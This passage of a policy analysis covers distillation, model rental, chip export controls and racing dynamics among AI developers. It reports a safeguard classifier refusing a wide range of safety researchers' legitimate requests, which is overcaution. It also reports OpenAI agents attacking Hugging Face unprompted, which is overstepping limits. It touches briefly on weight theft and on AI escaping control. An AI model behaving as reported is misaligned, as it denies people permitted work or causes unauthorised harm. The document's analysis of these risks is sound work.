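A follower can skip collecting and training by giving its research work to the rival's model. In the example, it would then trail the leader's internal model by only the two months of in-house use, and the ratio of task lengths would fall from 2.6 to 1.4.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used Claude Code this way, for "code generation, analysis, and refinement" in its internal software development. They don't say how much of the company's work involved Claude Code, or whether any of that work was training models. Anthropic's allegations against Alibaba, SenseTime and Zhipu (sections 3 and 6) are more specific about research tasks.

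A renter needs only as much help as its engineers can use, not the large and varied collection of replies that a distiller needs. The renter's requests are hard to distinguish from those of any other software company. The renter can also save the records and train on them later, so the two routes support each other.

A follower that rents access to a rival's model pays for every job, and the provider can close its accounts in the middle of a project. Any code and plans in its requests also pass through a competitor's computers. A distilled model runs on the follower's own machines, and that control may be worth falling a few more months behind.

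Fable's classifier for language-model development targets developers who rent the model as much as those who distill it. Kyle Chan told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own model development with Fable. That seems too strong for the everyday parts of the work. Anthropic says the classifier leaves most AI research alone, and a request to make a data-loading program faster looks much the same whether it comes from a bank or from MiniMax. A follower can still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model for the work the classifier does catch.

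This protection also hinders honest researchers. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, people who work on AI safety complained that Fable had refused a wide range of their requests. One commenter from METR wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would make it much harder to measure a model's ability to do AI research.

### What gets out when nobody can query the model

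When a developer announces what a withheld model can do, rivals learn what to aim for. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview when it announced the model, and followers could see from them which abilities were within reach, though not how to build them. Followers take less risk in pursuing an approach they know works.

Long reasoning is a good example. Buck and Anders say OpenAI was at first secretive about training models to reason through reinforcement learning, and that they have heard OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after the public first saw o1. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leading company deploys an impressive model, then other developers work out the key advances and copy them. In its view, distillation speeds up the copying, but the copying starts once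 a model is in use, so a leader can delay it by not deploying.

A follower can also train on published work, such as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, without querying the model that produced them. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs that a program can check. But a finished proof omits most of the search that led to it, and being good at mathematics doesn't mean knowing which training experiment to run.

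Products built with a withheld model release some of its output. Direct access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting, but the model also powers Claude Security, which scans software for flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic offers Claude Security to all its enterprise customers, so they can see repairs suggested by a model they can't prompt freely. Buck and Anders expect companies to sell more finished products like this, partly because such products are more profitable. They also think these products reveal less about the underlying model than a general service does.

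Employees share knowledge when they talk to outsiders and when they change jobs. In the same post, Buck guesses that joining a leading company would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He means information useful for making AI safe, and he already hears a lot from friends in the industry, so the figure isn't a direct measure of a follower's lag. He also says researchers sometimes volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets. An employee who leaves with knowledge of a training method may help a follower more than a million model replies would, because customers never see the method.

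Stealing the weights of the leader's best model would remove the whole lag, and a thief with enough chips to run the model could immediately use it for research. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that the leading American company has kept for its own research. The stolen copy would still become outdated as the leader trained new models.

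Withholding a model probably doesn't make its weights easier for outsiders to steal and may make them harder to steal, according to Delaney and colleagues, who worry more about employees who already have access. But it gives outsiders more reason to steal the weights, because they can't buy the same help legally or illegally. Anthropic judges that a determined and well-funded state could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unfiltered biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing its weights, though it doesn't think such states are currently making this a priority. Stolen weights would also give the state the model's research skills.

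### Why companies sell or withhold, and what spreads as a result

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, ten expected companies to keep them in-house, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The sample wasn't random, and the interviews predate Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

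Money was the most common reason given for expecting companies to release their best models. One start-up founder said leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. This pressure favours selling skills that many customers will pay for, such as programming and long agent tasks, which followers also want for research engineering. The pressure applies even to dangerous abilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a reason to widen access to the Astra features it restricts.

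Safety restrictions slow the spread of research ability only if they cover that ability. OpenAI limits Astra's use for hacking, but a follower can still copy its programming skills. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking ability, which also denied followers access to its programming skills. Better classifiers could therefore speed up the spread of research ability, because a company that can block dangerous requests no longer has to withhold the whole model.

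In 12 of the 25 interviews, researchers said that releasing a model that accelerates research could speed up competitors. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* likewise argues that a company with sole use of such a model has strong reason to keep it to itself. Researchers in ten interviews mentioned scarce computing power. One former researcher at a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would be a poor use of it.

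A company can also satisfy both motives by selling a weaker version of its best model. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that developers would keep their largest models private, partly for fear of distillation, and distil them into cheaper ones for customers. A follower that copied the cheaper model perfectly would appear to have caught up if compared only with released models, but it would still trail the private one.

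*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models is itself dangerous, because it concentrates power and leaves society less time to react. The author concedes that release lets rivals use the model to automate their own research or distil it, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback. As a compromise, the author proposes releasing the model but blocking its use for developing leading AI systems, which is close to what Anthropic tried with Fable.

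How long this compromise lasts may depend on how close the competition is. While several companies sell similar models, any company that withholds its best models loses customers to the others. Buck and Anders point out that a company whose AI had put it well ahead in research would face much less of this pressure. It could keep its best models in-house for longer, just when they were most useful to a follower.

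## How much computing power does a follower need to use what it has copied?

A follower that copies a leader's model through distillation still needs chips to run thousands of copies of it, and probably many more to run the experiments those copies propose. A follower with a perfect copy but a tenth of the leader's chips might do research at about a third of the leader's speed. Chinese developers were already short of advanced chips in 2026, and in November the US government moved to restrict the chips they rent abroad.

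### Running agents and running experiments

Research compute is the computing power a company uses for research, as opposed to serving customers or training the finished product. The agent in section 1 has to find out whether cleaner data help. Chips run the agent itself, which is called inference, while it reads papers, writes code and interprets results. When it trains a test model on the cleaned data, other chips run that experiment, often for hours.

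In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any given time on its main internal platform. If one chip can serve 20 agents, which is a guess, running them would take 1,500 chips. If each agent also kept one chip busy with an experiment, as in PostTrainBench, the experiments would take another 30,000. Many agents only write code, but even if one in ten had an experiment running, the experiments would need 3,000 chips, twice as many as the agents themselves. A single experiment on a large model can also occupy hundreds of chips.

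Before agents became common, experiments used most of the computing power at OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of the company's research and development computing in 2024. The other 90% was used for training that didn't directly produce a model on sale. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

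OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though it may have started from almost nothing. According to the software developer Willison (2026), an OpenAI chart shows that the median researcher there went from spending near zero on agents in February to about $165 a day in July and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the summer jump came when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A follower with 500 researchers each spending $600 a day would spend $300,000 a day in total, although running its own distilled model might cost less.

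### A tenth of the chips

A simple formula shows what a shortage of chips does to a follower that has copied the leader's model perfectly:

*R* = *K*^*α* × *E*^(1−*α*)

*R* is research input, *K* is the computing power that runs agents, and *E* is the computing power for experiments. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agents have. If the leader has 1 unit of each and the follower has a tenth as much, the follower's research input is

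0.1^*α* × 0.1^(1−*α*) = 0.1

whatever the value of *α*. Economists call this constant returns to scale: a tenth of every input gives a tenth of the result.

Progress probably rises more slowly than research input, because agents duplicate each other's work and a sensible developer runs the most promising experiments first. If progress rises with the square root of research input, the follower's speed is

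√0.1 ≈ 0.32

or 32% of the leader's. In a year, it makes just under four months of the leader's progress.

This example leaves out people, who still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They argue that in a company that spends its money well, an input's share of spending equals its weight in the formula. Suppose staff therefore have a weight of one third and computing power two thirds. A follower with as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the chips has a research input of 0.1^(2/3), or about 0.22, and progresses at 46% of the leader's speed. As agents take over more of the work, the weight of staff falls towards zero and the follower's speed falls towards 32% of the leader's. Automation can therefore slow a follower that has plenty of talent but few chips, relative to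 the leader, even if it copies the agents perfectly.

The difference in speed would shrink over time, since the follower has easier discoveries left to make. In the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency, which rises as models need less training compute to reach the same level, grows in proportion to research input over the long run. If both developers expanded their research equally fast, the follower would settle at a tenth of the leader's efficiency and then improve at the same rate. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so a tenfold deficit is a lag of about two years. This calculation leaves out the extra speed that better models bring. It also assumes that the follower learns nothing more from the leader, but papers, departing employees and further distillation would all shorten the lag.

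### When experiments are the bottleneck

In the example, the follower is short of agents and experiments by the same proportion, so the result doesn't depend on whether one can replace the other. That would matter a great deal if the follower tried to make up for missing experiments with extra agents, for instance by distilling a small model that needs little compute to run. The table gives the follower's speed as a percentage of the leader's under three assumptions, with agents and experiments weighted equally.

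| Follower's computing power, compared with the leader's | Agents fully replace experiments: *R* = (*K* + *E*)/2 | Agents partly replace them: *R* = √(*KE*) | Agents can't replace them: *R* = the smaller of *K* and *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth for agents, a tenth for experiments | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| the same for agents, a tenth for experiments | 74% | 56% | 32% |
| ten times as much for agents, a tenth for experiments | 225% | 100% | 32% |

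In the last column, experiments are the bottleneck. Even with ten times as many agents as the leader, the follower moves at only 32% of the leader's speed, because most of its agents lack the computing power to test their ideas. The leader's agents face the same limit, so the leader gains less from automation than one would expect from the number of agents it runs.

Good judgement eases the computing bottleneck, because an agent that picks the right experiment first gets more from each chip than one that tries ten bad ideas. But judgement is the skill that a follower is least likely to pick up from a model's outputs (section 6), so the developer with the fewest chips may also use them less efficiently.

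Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. In 2025 Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far staff and computing power for experiments can replace each other by looking at how AI companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that experiments may have to grow as models grow, in which case a fixed number of chips supports fewer useful experiments each year. An AI company could settle much of this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. It would be far cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

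Some evidence suggests that large experiments are hard to do without. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, which found that pre-training efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A follower that can afford only small experiments might miss improvements that appear at large scale. It might also be unable to use them. To show how bad this could get, Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula for capability:

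*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If both equal 1 for the leader, a follower with the same algorithms and a tenth of the training computing power scores 0.1 × 0.1, or a hundredth of the leader's score. Under the more usual formula, *A* × *T*, it would score a tenth.

### Can a better model make up for missing chips?

Better agents can make up for having fewer of them, up to a point. Cunningham and colleagues measure a model's quality by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (section 5). Their estimates imply that each extra point has the same effect as having 16% to 35% more agents. A follower with a tenth of the leader's agents would therefore need a model 8 to 15 points better than the leader's to do the same amount of work. That is roughly 8 to 16 months of progress at OpenAI's pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.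 Even a perfect copy would only match the model it copied, so it would not give the follower this lead. The estimate is weak because it combines two separate studies and partly rests on models from 2023 or earlier.

Chips would matter less if a copied model could keep improving itself without any more of them. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it would start. They multiply three quantities:

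- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1% (about 1%)
- how much research effort grows when the model gains one point on the index (unknown)
- how many points the model gains for a given improvement in algorithms (about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement)

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1, which requires each point to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% required, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated.

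By this estimate, a follower with a fixed supply of chips can't copy one good model and rely on it for all further progress. But the figure may be rising, and its calibration is very rough. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck, including experiments, isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even if that happened, a leader with ten times the chips would have a tenfold advantage in running the same process.

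### Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad

The one-tenth figure in these examples is an assumption. Chinese developers' actual computing power is hard to estimate because some of it belongs to foreign companies in other countries.

Since the early 2020s, the US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that by the middle of the decade a Chinese company couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia alone had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it served American companies, but much was for ByteDance, the owner of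 TikTok, and other Chinese firms. More recently, according to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

Moonshot has forecast that losing all its overseas computing power would at least double the time between its major models (section 5), which gives a rough idea of how much it depends on that supply. If each model takes a fixed amount of computing, a doubled interval means that about half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. If progress instead rises with the square root of research input, as in the example, a doubled interval means that about three quarters is abroad. Both figures are guesses, because the company could also respond by training smaller models.

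Shortages of computing power first showed up in running models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Moonshot had publicly acknowledged complaints that Kimi K2 was slow, and that DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. A developer that can barely serve its customers has to divert chips from that work to run research agents.

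### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on renting computing power, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

A US rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security will decide each application on its merits, and systems that only recommend products or videos can qualify for an exemption. The rule also covers data centres that train models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote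 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a Chinese company can't avoid it by having someone else do the training.

"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units:

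12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre with 760 such chips is far too small to pre-train a flagship model quickly, but it could do a lot of research. At 20 agents to a chip, it could run about 15,000 agents. In roughly eight days, it could also repeat the computing that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1, which took about 147,000 chip-hours.

Developers might find it easier to continue research than pre-training under the rule. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centres together if they are linked and can share work. Pre-training needs that kind of connection, but many agents and small experiments could run at separate sites. It isn't clear how much room this leaves. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, finds the text unclear on whether the threshold applies to each customer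 or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to all together, ten developers renting 100 chips each would exceed it.

The rule also makes it harder to add capacity in the countries where Chinese developers have rented it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to data centres of any size in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

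Data centres that already served Chinese companies got 90 days. According to VOA, BIS said in guidance published on 1 December that some of them must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. AnJie Broad stresses that applying by then isn't enough. Some owners had apparently begun looking for other customers by November, when The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American companies to replace Chinese demand. Over roughly the same weeks, the price of renting a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, fell from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. If US developers take over the freed capacity, the rule will increase the leaders' computing power as well as reduce the followers'.

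The rule may not survive in its current form. BIS is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubts about the rule's legal basis. BIS previously advised that selling computing power as a service wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, which suggests it thought it lacked that authority. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice, according to National Law Review, so companies that considered their rentals legal could face penalties for past business.

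### Delays so far, and Huawei's chips

The delays blamed on the rule are still forecasts. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, already late for other reasons, might slip into 2027 because of the new restrictions (section 5). At Moonshot's usual pace, a successor to Kimi K3 would be due around January 2027, and a 12-month gap between the two releases would move it to July. The July date assumes Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power. The delay could be shorter if BIS grants some licences or some data centres stay below the threshold.

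Chinese developers' main alternative is Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around these chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers. That depends on how reliably Huawei's systems work over long periods and how much developers can still get out of the Nvidia chips they have. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers the real benchmark to be how well Chinese models perform when developers train them entirely on domestic chips.

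Long training runs are the hardest test of a new chip, since a fault in one part can stop thousands of chips at once. Faults may do less harm in research. If an experiment on eight chips crashes, the developer loses only that experiment, and an agent that stops can start again on another chip. Huawei's chips could therefore be useful for research before they are good enough to train a flagship model. But Chinese developers also need them for training and for serving customers, so they may not have any to spare for research.

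### Does distillation defeat chip controls?

One argument against chip controls is that Chinese developers have built competitive models despite them. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, a 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, points to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, which ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips. Distillation seems to strengthen the argument, because restricting a follower's chips looks pointless if the follower can copy what others used enormous computing power to discover.

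Eight chips are enough to run one copy of GLM-4.5, but not to train it or to run thousands of agents and their experiments. Distillation saves some training computing. If a follower divided its research and development computing as OpenAI did in 2024, with 10% for final training runs, and distillation halved that part, the follower would save 5% of the total. It could save more by skipping experiments, because a rival's answers contain the results of work the rival has already done. But this only helps the follower rediscover what the leader knows. To find something new, or to keep up once the leader stops selling its best models, the follower has to run its own experiments.

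A follower can use a rival's chips by querying its model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests to Claude, in which case Anthropic's computers did the work. A developer whose engineers use Claude Code likewise doesn't need its own chips to run those agents. Paid access replaces the computing power needed for agents for as long as the accounts stay open. The follower still needs other chips, perhaps a few thousand, to run its experiments, because a coding agent subscription doesn't include them.

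## Would copying narrow the lead or speed up the race?

Copying could both narrow the lead and speed up the race. It keeps a follower within months of the leader and limits how much further ahead the leader can get by speeding up its own research. But it also makes a lead less profitable, which gives leaders a reason to move faster and share less. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether automation speeds up the follower's research as well as the leader's.

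### A simple model of catching up

Suppose the leader's best model gains *g* points a year on some index of capability. The follower gains *h* points a year from its own research, plus a share *d* of the gap between the two, because a larger gap leaves more to learn. If the gap is *G* points, then

change in *G* per year = *g* − *h* − *dG*

The gap stops changing when it reaches

*G* = (*g* − *h*) / *d*

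Here *d* covers everything the follower learns from the leader, from papers and former employees as well as from distillation.

With *g* = 15, *h* = 9 and *d* = 1.5, the gap settles at 4 points, which is 3.2 months of progress for the leader. A *d* of 1.5 means the follower makes up about an eighth of the gap each month. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the others in this section that come from the formula.

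| Case | *g* | *h* | *d* | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 15 | 9 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Leader's research triples in speed | 45 | 9 | 1.5 | 24 | 6.4 |
| Leader's triples, follower's doubles | 45 | 18 | 1.5 | 18 | 4.8 |
| Both triple | 45 | 27 | 1.5 | 12 | 3.2 |
| Both triple, and so does copying | 45 | 27 | 4.5 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Leader's triples, copying halves | 45 | 9 | 0.75 | 48 | 12.8 |

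If automation speeds up only the leader, the gap grows sixfold and the lag doubles. If the follower's own research also becomes three times as fast, the lag returns to 3.2 months. A follower that has copied good research agents but lacks the chips to use them fully (section 8) might fall between these two cases.

AI agents could also speed up the copying, for example by rebuilding a published method in days instead of weeks. If every rate triples, the gap stays at 4 points and the lag shrinks to about a month. In the last row, the leader's research accelerates while defences against distillation halve what the follower learns, and the follower ends up more than a year behind.

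Copying ordinary skills, such as writing better summaries, affects only *d*. Copying the ability to do research also raises *h*, and the follower keeps that gain even if the leader later closes its accounts. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes the extreme case: if Chinese developers could distil a model capable of recursive self-improvement, Beijing would never need to copy the US again.

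In the first row, the follower gains 15 points a year, the same as the leader. Nine of those points come from its own work and six, or 40%, come from the leader. Nobody has measured the real share. mtslive's *America First* lists it among figures that would be good to have, describing it as how much of any non-US release depends on what US models had already shown in public.

The closest estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP calculated that the leading US developers' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself put them 13 months ahead. Relying partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its own student models, IFP then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a similar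 view from the researcher Saif Khan, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has also written for IFP, so the two estimates may not be independent. In the formula, the lag doubles if distillation accounts for half of *d* and the follower loses it.

### The same lag can hide a larger gap

In two rows of the table the follower is 3.2 months behind, but the gap is 4 points in one and 12 in the other because progress is faster in the second. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that restrictions on chips and distillation could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If progress is 15 points a year, nine months is a gap of about 11 points, and at 45 points a year it is about 34.

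The lag can even shrink while the gap grows. Suppose the leader's research triples in speed, as in the second row. The follower is still catching up with the leader's earlier, slower progress, and the widening gap gives it more to copy. After 2.5 months, it reaches the level the leader had when the speed-up began, so its lag has fallen from 3.2 months to 2.5. The gap has meanwhile grown from 4 points to about 9, so a government watching only the lag would wrongly think the follower was catching up.

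The usual measure of the lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01 contrasts it with a forward-looking measure, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two measures agree when both developers are improving at the same steady pace, but they differ if the follower loses access to the leader's models. In the second row, a follower 6.4 months behind that could no longer learn anything from the leader would need 32 months to cover 24 points at 9 points a year.

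### Could a lead become decisive?

The argument that copying could speed up the race starts from the idea that AI research can accelerate itself. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued that AI systems able to improve AI software might set off accelerating progress even with a fixed supply of chips. The scenario *AI 2027* describes a similar process, with the leading company's automated researchers doing more and more of the work while a Chinese rival follows only months behind.

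The formula shows why people who hold this view don't find a short lag reassuring. Suppose the leader's pace doubles every three months and the follower's own research never speeds up. The lag eventually settles at

lag = ln(1 + *r*/*d*) / *r*

where *r* is the growth rate of the leader's pace, 2.77 a year in this case. If *d* is still 1.5, the lag is about 4.5 months, which would look unremarkable on a chart. But the leader would have gained nearly three times as many points as the follower since the acceleration began, and the gap would double every three months.

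Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a less extreme version of the argument. The company expects an advantage in computing power to compound as AI does more of the research, and thinks the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both distillation and evasion of chip controls. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will give its holder a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons.

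The weakest step is from a better model to power over a rival state. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too, and how China would react if it saw that advantage developing. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, nobody should assume that the US would still control it. A leader 24 points ahead would still need time to build weapons or factories, and the follower would improve during that time.

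The opposing view is that capability spreads quickly and the advantage goes to whoever uses it best. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI changes an economy only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, which may take decades. If so, a lead of a few months matters little. Advocates of open-weight models often add that wide access is desirable because it keeps any one company or government from controlling the technology.

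Good evidence supports the first half of this view, that capability spreads. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Epoch AI also compares the effect of knowing that something is possible (section 7) to the effect of the first four-minute mile.

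People who agree that models spread still disagree about who benefits. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025 but thought the US would keep its advantage, because a country with few chips can still build a leading model but can't run nearly as many copies of it. Independent tests still placed Chinese models months behind in 2026, so his forecast was too optimistic, but his argument doesn't depend on an exact match. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is most likely to pull ahead in applications, such as robots and automated factories, even if its models are a year or two behind.

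The main weakness of the diffusion view is that its evidence comes from a period of slower progress. A seven-month wait was short when the leader gained about 9 points in that time, but at three times the pace the leader would gain 26. The examples also involve products that outsiders could use or study, and a leader that uses its research agents only internally gives followers much less to learn from (section 7).

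If the leader's research only doubles or triples in speed and then levels off, the diffusion view seems closer to the truth, because even a follower that doesn't speed up settles about half a year behind. The concentration view holds only if the acceleration continues, the follower's research doesn't keep up, and the leader turns its models into economic or military power before the follower catches up. The evidence from 2026 supports at most the start of such an acceleration. Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled (section 1), and its staff said AI still worked mainly as an assistant.

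### Is it still worth being first?

A developer earns most from a new model while nobody else has one as good. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns an extra $500 million a month until a rival sells an equivalent. The developer loses $400 million if a copy appears after 3.2 months and profits by $1.2 billion if it appears after 6.4 months.

Osmonbekov (2026) put this question to two analysts in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Jay Ritter, an expert on such listings, thought doubts about future profits would weigh more with investors than any benefit from Anthropic's status as a strategic company. Harrison Rolfes of the research company PitchBook compared Claude to a new car and its copies to used ones. He thought business customers would pay more for the original, partly because American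 companies didn't yet trust Chinese models. If Rolfes is right, the extra $500 million a month in the example would shrink but not vanish when the copy appeared.

Copying showed little sign of having discouraged investment by mid-2026. Anthropic was preparing for a listing that could value it at $1 trillion, and even Ritter called its revenue growth incredible. The company also seems willing to pay to keep copiers out. Its new safeguards might cost 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times article, though Anthropic also gives national security as a reason for them.

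A leader that expects to be copied can keep its best models in-house for longer, or release each successor before copies of the last one arrive, rather than invest less. Faster releases speed up the race directly. If its lead is three months, a developer that spends an extra month on safety tests gives up a third of the time it has the best product.

AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling any models but ByteDance's own. The Information attributed the ban to fear of the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that distilling Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake.

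The formula supports Zhang. Raising *d* shrinks the gap but never makes it negative, so a follower can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's. Suppose the follower moves some researchers from original work to copying, which lowers *h* from 9 to 6 and raises *d* from 1.5 to 2.5. Its lag falls slightly, from 3.2 to 2.9 months. But if the leader then blocked the copying, the follower would progress at 6 points a year instead of 9.

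Many developers may copy anyway. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some did it "just to be fast", because they were short of chips and good data and faced fierce competition at home. A Chinese developer that stopped copying to do original research could lose customers within months to rivals that kept copying. A reader of the newsletter objected that Chinese solar cell makers also followed for years before they overtook their competitors. Copying can fund later original research, provided the developer eventually switches to it.

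### Does a close race make developers less careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

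If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*

where Δ is its lead over the second team. (If this comes to more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.) Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the leading team chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2. It would do so, because a small chance of success beats none. When the leading team chooses 0.4, the second team can win only by taking no precautions at all, which guarantees disaster, so it has no reason to try. The leader therefore accepts a 60% risk. If copying cut the lead to 0.2, it would accept 80%.

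Information also raises the danger in this model of the race. With two teams at maximum enmity, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 67% when everyone knows every team's capability. A follower that sends a rival's AI model millions of requests learns a lot about how good it is, so selling access to models brings the real race closer to full information.

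Several of the model's assumptions fail for distillation:

- Armstrong and colleagues assign each team's capability independently. When followers copy, the leader's progress also raises theirs, so a leader that cuts corners to get ahead gains less from it.
- There is a single finish and a single winner. Developers actually release one model after another, and Anthropic itself says that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line.
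- Only the winner can cause a disaster. A follower's model could also do serious harm, even if a better one already exists.
- Enmity stays fixed whatever the lead. If a follower will soon have most of what the leader has, coming second costs less. Should copying halve both Δ and *e*, the leader's safety level would not change.

The fourth point matters most because it means copying might not make the leader less careful. The effect depends on whether copying shrinks the lead more than it shrinks the value of winning. If developers believe the first company to fully automate research will stay ahead permanently, they will value winning no matter how much followers copy, and a narrower lead will make the race more dangerous.

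The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts for real companies, but the basic concern is widespread. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies on both sides to release models without prudent safety testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. Situational Awareness likewise treats every month of lead as time for safety work. Both conclude that the US should widen its lead, a conclusion that would serve the interests of any US developer.

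### What happens if the leaders slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He wants third-party evaluators inside each leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

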